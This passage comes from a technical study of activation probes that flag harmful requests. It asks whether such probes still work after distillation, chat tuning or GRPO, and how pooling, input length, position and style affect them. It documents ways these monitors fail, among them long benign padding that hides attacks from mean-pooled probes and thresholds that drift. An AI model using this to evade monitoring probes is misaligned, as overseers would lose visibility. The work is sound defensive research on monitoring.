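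A modest loss is still possible. For the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the 95% interval extends down to −0.045, and the true uncertainty is larger because any two of the eight test rounds share most of their training prompts. Tsatsos therefore claims similar observed accuracy, not equivalence. The results also vary across prompt groups. In a check with one fixed layer per family, the AUC for the distilled Llama fell by 0.019 on average, but by 0.125 on prompts about historical events and 0.062 on prompts about privacy. It rose slightly across the other six groups combined.

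The losses are small partly because the successors separate the two classes better than their base models do. The refitted probe beat the original probe in cell A for all eight successors, by 0.003 to 0.052, so the frozen probe could do worse than the refitted probe and still match its old score.

In the distilled models the frozen probe also kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than cos θ predicts in every family. Tsatsos suggests that part of the turn lies at right angles to w. This could explain the excess only if the refitted probe also gained little from that part. If activations within each class varied equally in all directions, a refitted probe would use that part fully, and the frozen probe's share would still be cos θ. The refitted probe could gain little if prompts of the same class already vary a lot in those directions, or if about 400 training prompts are too few to learn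 them. The excess may also be partly chance, since it rests on four family averages (p = 0.035), and in the chat models the share was sometimes above cos θ and sometimes below it.

The harmfulness direction did not turn unusually far. Tsatsos built 38 control directions the same way from labels unrelated to safety. Thirty-five used every possible division of the eight prompt groups into two sets of four. The other three used labels for prompts that open with "How", prompts of more than median length, and prompts with a capital letter on any word but the first. In the distilled models, the harmfulness direction turned slightly further than all 35 group-division directions in three families and slightly less than all of them in the fourth, with margins of about 0.01 in cosine. The prompt-length direction turned further than the harmfulness direction in every family. A correction for sampling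 noise, based on split halves, changed no cosine by more than 0.03. Sampling noise therefore does not explain the turns, which look like a general effect of distillation on these activations.

### Rankings and thresholds on new prompts

Tsatsos repeated the test on OR-Bench, using 655 toxic prompts and 1,319 benign ones that sound harmful. The frozen probe's AUC changed by −0.015 to +0.042 in the distilled models and rose by 0.011 to 0.053 in the chat models. The drop of 0.015, in the distilled Qwen2.5-32B, was small but statistically distinguishable from zero.

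Refitting did not always help. In the chat version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the probe refitted on XSTest scored 0.735 on OR-Bench, while the frozen one scored about 0.763. A refitted probe's score is therefore an upper bound only for data like its training set.

The false alarm rate changed much more than the AUC. At the default threshold of zero, the base models' probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sound harmful when run on the base models, and 38% to 68% when run on the distilled models. The ranking of prompts hardly changed, so the likely cause is a general rise in scores. Checking only the AUC would miss this problem, and the reused probes would block many more harmless requests, so the threshold needs checking in cell B even when the direction does not.

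### Other concepts and other kinds of training

Truth probes also transfer well to chat models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) applied probes from the Llama-3.1-8B base model to its fine-tuned and chat versions on six sets of true and false statements. The base-model probes classified the statements about as accurately as probes fitted on the later models, and the truth directions in the base and later models had high cosine similarity.

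Refusal may be less stable, since safety training targets it directly. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compares refusal directions in base and later versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, layer by layer and with bootstrap checks. According to Tsatsos's summary, the way a model computes refusal depends on the training method, and some methods produce a distinct mechanism. A good result for a probe that detects harmful requests therefore doesn't show that a probe for whether the model will refuse will also work.

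There is much less evidence on reasoning RL. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos tested a SimpleRL-Zoo checkpoint for each of the four base models. SimpleRL-Zoo is a public collection of models trained from their bases by reinforcement learning alone. On the XSTest prompts, the checkpoints' activations were almost identical to those of the base models. The cosine between the two models' activations for the same prompt averaged at least 0.9998 (an angle of about 1° or less), compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled models. The harmfulness directions of the base and RL models had a cosine of at least 0.999, and the frozen probe's AUC changed by at most 0.002.

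Tsatsos does not conclude that reasoning RL leaves probes intact, because the model changed too little to test this. Tsatsos also did not record which of the three SimpleRL-Zoo releases for Qwen2.5-Math-7B the run used. The result is reassuring for someone who wants to monitor one of these checkpoints on short prompts, but it does not show whether probes would still work after longer or stronger RL.

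### What the angle depends on

The angle between two directions depends on the units of each coordinate. In an invented example with two coordinates, the first has a standard deviation of 20 across prompts and the second has a standard deviation of 1. If δ_A is (10, 1) and δ_B is (10, −1), the cosine between them is 0.98, which suggests that almost nothing has changed. After we divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, the vectors become (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1), with a cosine of −0.6. The large first coordinate had hidden the reversal in the second. If the first coordinate had reversed instead, the raw cosine would have been −0.98 and the rescaled one 0.6.

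Language models have coordinates like this, and a few of them take very large values. Tsatsos therefore divided both models' activations by the base model's standard deviations before computing θ. Dividing each model's activations by its own standard deviations instead changed the cosines at the chosen layers by at most 0.013. Without rescaling, the cosines for the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on the held-out prompts, so Tsatsos did not interpret the raw values.

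Lee and Kondor prove that a model's coordinates can change even more freely than this without any change in its behaviour. They consider the last step of a language model, where a matrix Λ turns the final activation h(x) for an input x into a score for every possible next token. Suppose that a second model, with activations h′(x) and matrix Λ′, gives the same scores for every input:

Λ′h′(x) = Λh(x)

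If Λ′ has full rank, solving this equation gives h′(x) = Mh(x), where M is a fixed matrix. If Λ also has full rank and the activations h(x) span the whole space, M is unique and invertible. Models with identical outputs can therefore differ at this layer only by an invertible linear map, plus a constant shift if the last step includes an offset for each token.

The reverse also holds. Choose any invertible M, replace h with Mh and Λ with ΛM⁻¹, and the outputs stay the same. The concept direction becomes Mδ, which may point almost anywhere. To keep its scores, a probe must change its weights from w to (Mᵀ)⁻¹w, because

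(Mᵀ)⁻¹w · Mx = w·x

A frozen probe computes w·Mx instead and can fail completely, even though the model behaves exactly as before and a refitted probe would work perfectly. So a large angle is not evidence that a model now treats harmful requests differently. The formulas also show that M changes δ and w differently, so the angle between two models' class-mean directions need not match the angle between their probes' weights.

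The proof covers only the final layer, but most probes read the middle layers, where Lee and Kondor expect that symmetries may be weaker or only approximate. A successor's outputs also differ from its base's, though a second theorem shows that models with nearly the same outputs must be nearly related by a linear map at the final layer.

A frozen probe can work on a successor because training starts from the base model's weights, and so from its coordinates. Models with separate origins lack this common starting point, so Lee and Kondor had to fit a map to move 11 probes from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to Mistral-7B. They fitted it using unlabelled texts run through both models. After the transfer, the five probes for broad concepts had AUCs from 0.67 (jailbreak attempts) to 0.97 (sentiment). The same procedure gave 0.51 to 0.63 in a control model with random weights. A similar map could help when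 a successor's frozen probe fails in cell B. If a linear map fitted on unlabelled text restores the old probe's score, the concept has probably survived in new coordinates.

### A large rotation after GRPO

Nabi compared the direction between mathematics problems and trivia questions before and after reinforcement learning, and found a far larger turn than Tsatsos did. The average cosine was 0.453, a turn of about 63°, and near layer 15 it fell to 0.173, or 80°. The activations also moved: for the same prompt, the cosine between them before and after training was 0.99 at the first layer and 0.49 at the last.

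The two studies' findings on transfer are compatible, because Nabi's AUC of 1.00 after GRPO comes from a refitted probe, and Nabi never tried the old one. The cos θ rule gives a rough estimate of what a frozen probe might have scored. If the refitted probe had a d′ of 5.7, the frozen one would have an AUC of about 0.97 at the average cosine, which would satisfy many users, but 0.76 at the lowest, which would be too low for them.

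The words of the prompts alone gave an AUC of 0.991, so the direction may mostly separate the vocabulary of mathematics from that of trivia. This weakens any conclusion about how the model represents reasoning, but it does not explain why the direction turned.

The two studies conflict on how far RL moves a model. In the SimpleRL-Zoo checkpoints, the harmfulness direction rotated by at most about 3°. In Nabi's comparison, the activations moved further than they did in Tsatsos's distilled models, which had trained on 800,000 samples. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning for up to 100 passes over the data changed activations at one middle layer by a cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) of about 0.11, compared with Nabi's average of 0.24 over all layers.

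The GRPO training that Nabi studied seems to have changed the model's abilities only slightly. The *Model Card for Qwen3-0.6B-GRPO-GSM8K-Think-Liger* reports that accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 56.33% to 60.65%. A large internal change can accompany a small gain in accuracy, but the mismatch is a reason to look closely at what Nabi compared.

#### Which model came before GRPO

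According to the model card and a second listing, *Qwen3-0.6B-GRPO-GSM8K-Think* (2025), GRPO started from Qwen/Qwen3-0.6B. This is not the pretrained base model, which Qwen publishes separately as Qwen3-0.6B-Base. Qwen3-0.6B could already write a thinking block before GRPO. When cmpatino tested it at that stage with thinking switched on, in *Qwen3-0.6B + GRPO on GSM8K*, it scored zero because it never finished thinking within the 256-token limit.

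Nabi describes the earlier model only as a "custom Qwen3-0.6B base implementation". This more likely means Qwen/Qwen3-0.6B than Qwen3-0.6B-Base, because Nabi's page for a different checkpoint, *Qwen3-0.6B RLVR-GRPO*, which appears under the name devshaheen, lists Qwen/Qwen3-0.6B as its base model. If so, the comparison isolates GRPO, but both models are reasoning models, so the result does not cover the step from a pretrained base. If the earlier model was Qwen3-0.6B-Base, the 63° turn includes all of Qwen's own post-training, and GRPO may have contributed little. In either case, this is not a clean comparison of a base model with the same model after reasoning RL.

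#### Other possible explanations

The drift could also come from a software difference, because "custom" may mean that Nabi's own code ran the earlier model while standard software ran the later one. A small difference in the calculations could then look like an effect of training. Such an error would probably grow with depth, as the measured drift does. Loading the same weights with both and confirming that the activations match would rule this out, but Nabi reports no such check.

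The choice of coordinates may explain some of the gap. Nabi computed the cosines from unscaled activations, where a few large coordinates can dominate. In Tsatsos's data, raw cosines were usually higher than rescaled ones. If the same is true of Nabi's data, 0.453 overstates the agreement. But the invented example above shows that a raw cosine can be too low as well as too high, so only a calculation with rescaled activations would show which applies here.

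The concept direction may have turned further because training acted on the concept directly. The checkpoint was trained on GSM8K, and Nabi drew part of the mathematics group from a GSM8K file of 7,473 problems, the size of the GSM8K training set. The model had therefore probably been trained on some of the test prompts. If training moved the activations for those prompts more than those for the trivia questions, δ would turn. Tsatsos's XSTest prompts have no such connection to the mathematics that SimpleRL-Zoo trained on. Nabi has no control directions, so he cannot tell whether this direction moved more than others.

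Token position may also matter. Nabi read the last token of a formatted prompt, just before the model generates its first word. Training that changes how answers begin could alter activations there more than it alters their average over the last eight tokens of a plain request.

The amount of change GRPO produces varies between runs. In *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models*, Ghosh, Bhargava and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and tracked the KL divergence, which measures how far a model's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. On science questions, the divergence stayed near zero for a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model and kept rising for the two larger ones. On GSM8K, the model with the highest accuracy had a relatively low divergence. These figures describe outputs, not activations, but they are a reason not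 to expect the same rotation of the concept direction from every GRPO run.

Most of these explanations are easy to test, because a model with 0.6 billion parameters runs on ordinary hardware. Someone could load Qwen3-0.6B-Base, Qwen/Qwen3-0.6B and the GRPO checkpoint with the same code, fit a harmful-request probe on each of the first two, and apply both probes unchanged to the third. Rescaled cosines and control directions would show whether the 63° turn remains, and the frozen probes would show whether it makes them perform worse.

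### Prompt tokens only

Tsatsos and Nabi both read activations only from prompts, so neither study tested a probe on any tokens from a reasoning trace. Their results belong in cells A and B and can't show how well a frozen probe would work in cell D.

After reasoning RL, results on prompts may not extrapolate to traces, because GRPO raises or lowers the probability of tokens that the model itself wrote. Prompt tokens have no such term in the training objective, so their activations change only because the same weights process the prompt and the trace. A model can therefore look almost unchanged on prompts and still differ noticeably from its base in the middle of a trace.

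The SimpleRL-Zoo checkpoints would be useful for testing this. Their scores in A and B are almost the same, so a clear difference between C and D would have to come from how the new weights process traces, or from the reasoning model processing its own text.

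## Testing the effect of length

Cells A and C share the base model, so any difference between them comes from the text. Length is easier to change on its own than the other differences between a trace and a short prompt, and it can make a probe fail through pooling alone.

### Pooling arithmetic

Suppose a harmful passage of 20 tokens adds 5 to the score of each of its tokens, and all other tokens score zero on average. Under mean pooling, the passage raises the score of a 100-token text by 20 × 5 / 100 = 1.0, but that of a 10,000-token text by only 0.01. A threshold of 0.5, halfway between the mean scores of harmless and harmful 100-token texts, would detect almost none of the harmful 10,000-token texts.

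Length degrades the ranking less than the threshold, at least in the simplest case. If each token's score also contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, averaging over n tokens reduces that standard deviation to 1/√n. The passage then raises the average score by 10 standard deviations at 100 tokens, which gives an AUC of almost 1, and by 1 standard deviation at 10,000 tokens, which gives an AUC of 0.76.

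Maximum pooling has the opposite weakness. The 20 harmful tokens still score around 5 however much text surrounds them, so harmful texts keep their high scores, but the scores of harmless texts rise. The highest of 100 independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.5, and the highest of 10,000 averages about 3.9. If each harmless token crosses the threshold with a probability of 0.1%, the chance of at least one false alarm in n tokens is

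1 − 0.999ⁿ

or 9.5% at 100 tokens and 99.3% at 5,000. Holding the longer text to 9.5% would take a per-token rate of 0.002%, which means raising the threshold from 3.1 to 4.1 standard deviations. The harmful passage would still clear that, so the classes remain separable and only the old threshold has failed.

### Correlated token scores

The false-alarm figures assume that token scores are independent. Real scores are correlated, which lowers the false-alarm rate. If tokens came in blocks of ten with identical scores, 5,000 tokens would amount to 500 independent draws, and the rate would be 39% instead of 99.3%.

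In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) measured this kind of correlation in five language models. They cut 500 texts to the same length, subtracted the average activation at each position, and compared the last token's activation with those of earlier tokens. In the shallow layers, the similarity vanished within a few tokens. In the deepest layers, it fell to a plateau that stretched across the whole text. Subtracting each text's own average activation removed the plateau, so the plateau comes from an offset that all tokens of a text share. The texts were short samples of ordinary writing. The measurement also covers all directions in the activation at once, so scores along a single w may be more or less correlated.

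Length has a smaller effect if the tokens in a text share an offset. Suppose that half of the noise variance is shared by all tokens in a text and half is independent for each token. Between 100 and 10,000 tokens, the expected maximum then rises from 1.8 to 2.7, instead of from 2.5 to 3.9 with fully independent noise. With the threshold still at 0.1% per token, about 4.5% of 100-token texts and 25% of 5,000-token texts trigger at least one false alarm, and some of these trigger many.

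The same correlation makes mean pooling worse, because averaging over more tokens can't remove an offset they all share. The passage's contribution still shrinks a hundredfold, but the noise hardly shrinks. The AUCs below are calculated from the same invented passage.

| Pooling rule and noise | AUC at 100 tokens | AUC at 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, independent noise | above 0.999 | 0.76 |
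| Mean, half of the variance shared | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Maximum, either kind of noise | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |

### The Gemini probe study

Kramár and colleagues measured both kinds of failure. They trained their probes on middle-layer activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash, using about 3,200 examples, nearly all of them short attack requests or short ordinary prompts. Cybersecurity experts selected and labelled the short attacks, which had fewer than 10,000 tokens.

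To make long harmless inputs, they took a coding request, had Gemini name public code repositories with related content, and placed the code before or after the request. These inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens, close to the model's limit. They built the long attacks similarly, with a harmful request at the start, at the end, or just before the last repository.

They set every threshold using only short validation text, minimising a weighted sum of errors in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. The results for six of the probes follow.

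| Probe | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long | False alarms, short | False alarms, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention in a rolling window | 8.58% | 3.03% | 0.7% | 1.23% |
| Linear, maximum of a moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 1.01% | 13.55% |
| Trained with attention, used with maxima | 8.35% | 0.0% | 1.88% | 43.97% |
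| Trained and used with maxima, 20 heads | 9.51% | 0.0% | 1.12% | 82.14% |

The mean-pooled probe almost stopped flagging anything. The attention probe's learned weights should have helped, but they must add up to 1 over the whole text. For 20 harmful tokens to receive half of the total weight, each needs about 49 times the weight of an ordinary token in a 1,000-token text, and about 45,000 times in a 900,000-token text. Training on short texts does not push the probe to learn a ratio that large.

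The rolling-window probe computes the attention-weighted mean within each stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest. Distant code can't dilute a window's mean, and a single odd token affects the result less than it would affect a plain maximum. But the probe's miss rate depends heavily on the threshold. When Kramár and colleagues cut the weight on missed attacks to a fifth of its former value, which raises the threshold, the same design missed 9.96% of the long attacks and 16.71% of the short ones.

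Plain maxima missed no long attacks, but a probe that flags 44% or 82% of harmless code would also flag many attacks for reasons unrelated to the attack. Text added after a request can raise a maximum but not lower it.

The false alarms also give a rough measure of how strongly correlation limits the damage. If a short text triggers an alarm with probability p and a long one with probability F, the long text behaves like

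ln(1 − F) / ln(1 − p)

independent short texts. For the rolling-window probe, the result is about 1.8. It is about 30 for the fifth probe in the table and about 150 for the sixth. A long input has at least 90 times as many tokens as even a 10,000-token prompt, so the rolling-window probe gets far fewer extra chances than a simple token count suggests. The estimate is loose, because the repositories add new content as well as length.

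The small test set adds some uncertainty. All the long-attack rates in the table fit whole numbers of misses out of 231, so 3.03% is probably seven missed attacks, with a 95% interval of about 1.5% to 6%. The 1.34% for the attention probe trained with long texts does not fit that total and probably comes from a slightly different set. That probe's training cost also rose 22-fold, mostly because the activations for inputs of up to a million tokens did not fit in the accelerators' memory and had to be moved in and out during training. Reasoning traces are much shorter, and a 10,000-token trace takes about 82 megabytes at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, at two bytes per number.

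#### Threshold errors and the missing AUC

Error rates at one threshold don't show whether the mean-pooled probe stopped ranking long attacks above long harmless inputs or only needed a different threshold. It flagged 0.87% of long attacks and 0.5% of long harmless inputs, which gives one point on the ROC curve. Because the curve never falls, a hit rate of t and a false-alarm rate of f put the AUC between t(1 − f) and 1 − f(1 − t). For the mean-pooled probe, that range is about 0.01 to 0.995. The rolling-window probe caught 96.97% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1.23%, so its AUC must be at least 0.957.

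The 99.13% figure is good evidence against using the old probe with its old threshold on such inputs, but weak evidence about what a new threshold could recover. The pooling arithmetic suggests that a 100-token request would contribute little to the pooled result among 900,000 tokens of code. An AUC on the long inputs would have settled this, but Kramár and colleagues report only error rates for them.

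Pooling may not be the whole problem either. Kramár and colleagues also had language models judge the inputs without a probe. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 11.37% of the short attacks and 55.41% of the long ones, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.58% and 6.06%, respectively. At least for the smaller model, long inputs made attacks harder to find, even though the model doesn't average token scores.

### Code repositories and reasoning traces

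Kramár and colleagues tested only user inputs, not the model's outputs. Their long inputs, which contain an attack surrounded by code, differ from reasoning traces in ways that affect the choice of pooling rule. A trace of 20,000 tokens is about 1/45 as long as one of these inputs. The model writes the trace, whereas people wrote most of the code. Most importantly, the code has little to do with the attack, while a trace is about the request throughout and usually restates it several times.

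Whether mean pooling works can depend on the concept, even on identical traces. Evidence of a harmful request may appear throughout a trace, in which case the mean loses little. But a label such as "the model is about to backtrack" applies to only a few tokens, and averaging over the whole trace will dilute their signal.

Results on shorter texts support this distinction. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on synthetic texts to recognise conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, and tested them on six other datasets. They compared the last token's score, the mean, the maximum, the maximum of rolling means, and two weighted averages, with weights either computed from the token scores (softmax) or learned (attention). The mean and the two weighted averages did best. In their view, this is because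 whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of its tokens. The two maximum rules came close only on a set of medical dialogues, where specific words may have been enough.

The order was reversed for false statements in a model's own answers. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compared pooling rules on answers from three models, with limits of 256 and 1,024 tokens. Maximum pooling had the highest average AUC in all six conditions. For Mistral-Nemo, the average answer grew from 237 tokens at the lower limit to 922 at the higher one, and maximum pooling's lead over mean pooling grew from 8.1 to 12.1 AUC points. This is consistent with dilution, but the prompts and the share of false answers also differed between the two limits, and the paper cautions against attributing the change to length alone. The researchers fitted these detectors to the task, so the result is only weak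 evidence about a frozen probe. It does show that maximum pooling can rank a model's own long answers well, despite the false alarms in Gemini.

### Position, norm and the first token

Even with a perfect pooling rule, a token's score can depend on its position in the text. The simplest cause is a change in the norm (vector length) of its activation. If the norm falls by 5% and the direction stays the same, w·x also falls by 5%, but the offset b does not change. In an invented example, harmful text has w·x = 50, harmless text has w·x = 46, and b is −48, so the scores are +2 and −2. After a 5% fall in the norm, they are −0.5 and −4.3. The probe then misses every harmful text, although it still ranks them all above the harmless ones.

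Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, measured how much norms vary in seven models. The figures below are standard deviations as a percentage of the mean norm, taken three-quarters of the way through the layers and averaged over ten text collections.

| Model | Generated tokens | Last prompt token | All prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
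| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 89.6% | 8.8% | 126.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.5% | 8.0% | 140.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 21.1% | 52.7% | 99.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 11.0% | 7.2% | 478.8% |

The large values for prompts in the Llama and Qwen models come mostly from the first few tokens. The first token acts as an attention sink, meaning that later tokens attend to it heavily whatever it contains, and its norm can be far larger than those of other tokens. After the first few tokens, the variation decreases. In most of the instruction-tuned models, the average norm of generated tokens at a given layer hardly changed from one position to the next. Norms were much less stable in the base Llama model when it generated text freely.

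A steady drift in the norm is therefore unlikely to explain a falling score for most instruction-tuned models, at least over ordinary answers. None of the seven models is a reasoning model, so the finding may not hold at position 20,000 of a trace. The norm also carries little information about the concepts being probed. Aparin and Gaintseva found that probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity did about as well on activations rescaled to unit length as on raw activations, while probes given only the norm stayed near chance. So if a probe's threshold fails on traces, an easy check is to refit the probe on unit-length activations from the original short texts; if the shift disappears, the norm caused it.

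The first token can cause a shift by itself. Suppose its score is −60 in every text because it is always the same start token. In a mean over 20 tokens, it contributes −3, and the probe's offset b adjusts to that during training. In a mean over 10,000 tokens, it contributes only −0.006. Long texts therefore score about 3 points higher than the short training texts, with no change in the concept direction or in any token's score. Leaving out the first few tokens in both fitting and testing avoids the problem. Tsatsos's probe already mostly avoids it because it uses a short window at the end of the prompt.

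Outliers at the first position can also distort the input rescaling. They may dominate a coordinate's standard deviation if it is computed over all prompt tokens, and the rescaling will then shrink that coordinate in every other token.

### Scores along the trace

To find out which of these effects is at work, we can save the score of every token in cells A and C before pooling, then plot each class's average score against position, both in tokens from the start and as a fraction of the trace. A jump in the first few tokens suggests an attention sink. If both classes drift together, the text is shifting the scores. If the gap between them closes, the token scores themselves have lost information. A jump where thinking ends and the answer begins more likely reflects the change in style than length.

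Only long traces have late positions, and wrong attempts at hard problems tend to run longer. The average at token 20,000 may therefore cover different problems from the average at token 500. Computing each curve from one fixed set of traces that all reach its last position avoids this.

*Ulterior Motives* (2026) gives an example of a threshold test by position, in a model that reasons in vectors instead of words. The researchers fitted a separate linear probe at each of six reasoning steps to recognise reasoning that carries a trigger for misaligned behaviour, then tested the probes under a new condition with 1,000 examples per class. Hits fell steadily from 887 at the first step to 563 at the sixth, while the number of ordinary examples classified correctly barely changed, from 906 to 917. If the scores in both classes follow bell curves of equal width, these counts imply that d′ fell from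 2.5 to 1.5. The second count would have risen much further if both classes' scores had shifted down by the same amount, so the classes moved closer together. Because each step had its own probe, the result doesn't show how a single frozen probe would have performed across all six.

### Truncation

Testing truncated traces takes almost no extra compute. The language models discussed here compute each token's activation from that token and the ones before it, so cutting off the end of a trace leaves the remaining activations unchanged, and one pass through the full trace gives the scores for every shorter version. The effect of length can then be measured by pooling the first 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 tokens of each trace and computing the AUC and the error rates separately at each length.

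A longer piece also reaches later positions, so this test alone can't separate the effect of length from that of position. Comparing 500-token windows from the beginning, middle and end of each trace, each pooled separately, holds length fixed. Any difference between the windows must then come from position or content. If the probe works well on every window but fails when its scores are pooled over the whole trace, pooling causes the failure.

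Truncation can remove the evidence for some labels. A label for the request still applies after 100 tokens, but a label for the final answer may depend on a decision that the model makes much later. In that case, the AUC should rise with the length of the piece, and a low AUC on short pieces does not indicate a flaw in the probe.

### Padding

Padding instead lengthens the short texts on which the probe succeeds by adding neutral text, such as encyclopaedia articles, code or unrelated prose. For the harmful-request probe, this means padding the 450 XSTest prompts to 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tokens. At the longest setting, one run processes 4.5 million tokens, a modest amount of compute for a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters.

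Where the padding goes matters, again because the model reads in only one direction. Padding placed after the request cannot affect the request's own activations. If the request has n₁ tokens with a mean score of s₁, and the padding has n₂ tokens with a mean score of s₂, the pooled mean is

(n₁s₁ + n₂s₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

If the padding scores the same after harmful and harmless requests, the gap between the classes shrinks to n₁/(n₁ + n₂) of its original size. If the measured gap shrinks less, the padding tokens carry information about the preceding request. That would be encouraging for reading traces, since most of a trace also comes after the request.

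Padding placed before the request moves the request to a later position and gives the model more to attend to, so the request's own scores may change too. Comparing those scores token by token with the unpadded ones measures this effect without pooling. Putting the padding first is also the only useful version of the test for a probe like Tsatsos's, whose eight-token window would otherwise contain only padding. Existing evidence suggests that the effect can occur. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) found that a model's attention to the relevant text and the accuracy of its answers both fell sharply as the context grew. A method that restored the attention also improved the accuracy.

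A third version repeats the original text until it reaches the required length. *LongGuard* (2026) used this control with six safety guard models, which classify text as safe or unsafe. As harmless filler lengthened the input from 250 to 32,000 tokens, the share of the decision token's attention that went to the unsafe passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1. With the unsafe passage repeated instead, its share was higher at 32,000 tokens than at 250. So the filler drew attention away from the passage, not length itself. The same comparison works for a probe. If its score drops with filler but holds with repetition, the cause is dilution. If it drops with both, position or length is more likely.

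No padding is guaranteed to be neutral for a given probe. Code might score low and crime news high, so it helps to score each filler text alone first and to use several kinds. Padding is also off-policy text unrelated to the request. Testing with it can show that length is enough to make the probe fail, but the failure may be less severe in a trace that keeps referring to the request.

### AUC and threshold error

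One graph should show the AUC at each length. A second should show the miss and false-alarm rates at the old threshold, along with the average score of the harmless texts. As length increases, mean pooling is likely to lower the AUC and raise the miss rate, while maximum pooling may raise the false-alarm rate without changing the AUC.

The false-alarm curve needs more data than the AUC. XSTest has 250 safe prompts, so a false-alarm rate of 1% amounts to two or three of them. Even if none triggers an alarm, the true rate could be as high as 1.2% at 95% confidence. Long harmless traces need no new labels when they come from requests already known to be harmless, so they are an easy way to enlarge this part of the test.

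The AUC should compare only texts of similar length, because otherwise a pooled score that merely tracks length can separate harmful requests from harmless ones. For instance, if the model refuses harmful requests after a short trace and works through harmless ones at length, a mean score that falls with length would rank the harmful traces higher and produce a high AUC. A classifier given only the token count shows how well length alone separates the two groups.

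If padding reproduces most of the drop from A to C, and the probes score well on individual windows from the traces, length and pooling are enough to explain the failure. If the probes already fail on short windows near the start of the trace, where little dilution is possible, length is not the main cause, and the text's style or authorship is the more likely explanation.

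## Testing the effect of style and of self-written text

Style and authorship are hard to separate in ordinary traces because the reasoning model writes all of them in its own style. A tester can separate the two by rewriting text and by having models read each other's traces.

### A shift along the probe's weights

If the style of a trace adds the same vector s to every activation, every score moves by w·s. In a hypothetical example, a probe's scores on short text average +1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class. Its AUC is 0.92, and at a threshold of 0 it misses 16% of the harmful requests. If w·s is −1.5, the averages on traces become −0.5 and −2.5. The AUC among traces is still 0.92, but at the same threshold the probe misses 69% of the harmful requests.

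Mixing traces and short prompts in a test set lowers the AUC, because harmful traces score barely higher than harmless short prompts. With half of each class in each style, the AUC is 0.87. It is 0.64 when all the harmful examples are traces and all the harmless ones are short prompts, and 0.99 when the styles are swapped. The probe is the same in all three cases, so a test set needs the same mix of styles in both classes.

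If w·s instead varies across traces independently of the label, with a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation of the scores grows from 1 to √2 and the AUC among traces falls from 0.92 to 0.84.

If the short training texts all share one style, a probe cannot learn from them to ignore s. Input rescaling can make this worse. A coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.1 among short prompts that moves by 1 in traces moves by 10 after rescaling. The size of w·s has to be measured because style and harmfulness are not random directions. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 1/64, so a shift in a random direction would be nearly orthogonal to w. Harmless text is enough to measure w·s, by subtracting the average activation of the short texts from that of the traces and taking the dot product of the result with w.

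### Thinking tokens and answer tokens

The end of the thinking block is a convenient place to look for such a shift, because the style changes abruptly there while the model, the problem and the author stay the same. In an informal case study published as a blog post, a researcher measured the shift in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The researcher sampled one response to each of 100 GSM8K problems, and one to each of 100 questions from several subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, with 100 questions per subject. At every layer, the researcher then subtracted the average activation of the thinking tokens from that of the answer tokens.

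From about layer 5, the two groups of tokens were clearly separated along this difference, and the gap grew with depth. The average projection onto the difference was negative before the tag that closes the thinking block and became positive at that tag.

Differences in vocabulary explain little of this. For each token that occurred in both regions, the researcher subtracted the midpoint between its average activation in thinking and its average in answers. The direction computed from these corrected activations had an average cosine of 0.88 with the original one. To control for position, the researcher also forced the model to leave its thinking block empty, which put the answer at the start of the response. The direction between thinking and these early answers had a cosine of 0.86 with the original.

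The direction of the shift depended on the subject. It was similar across mathematical subjects, and similar between philosophy and history, but cosines between the two groups were as low as about 0.32 (an angle of 71°). A shift measured on mathematics traces may therefore poorly predict the shift on requests about weapons.

An offset like this also affects a score averaged over a whole response. If thinking tokens score 1.5 lower than answer tokens, a response that is 90% thinking scores 0.6 lower than one that is half thinking, even if the concept is equally present in both.

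The study covers one distilled model. It cut responses off at 500 tokens for GSM8K and 1,025 for MMLU, so its answer tokens come only from problems that the model finished thinking about quickly. It didn't apply a probe for any other concept, so it doesn't show how much a harmfulness score would change. Since the model wrote both kinds of text, the shift from a person's short prompt to a trace could be larger.

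### Words that gave the label away

A lexical shortcut harms a probe differently from a shift, which moves both classes alike. With a shortcut, the probe has learned words or phrasings that happened to correlate with the label in its training data. In a set of short prompts, "weapon" and "illegal" may occur almost only in harmful requests. In a trace, the model may use both words to explain why it will decline, or to conclude that a question about a Python process is harmless.

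Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found strong signs of such shortcuts in Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models. They trained classifiers on the last token's activation, using harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset and harmful prompts from one of two other datasets. The classifiers were at least 98.8% accurate on held-out prompts from the same sources, but caught between 0% and 43% of the prompts in HarmBench and AdvBench, two sets of harmful prompts they had not seen.

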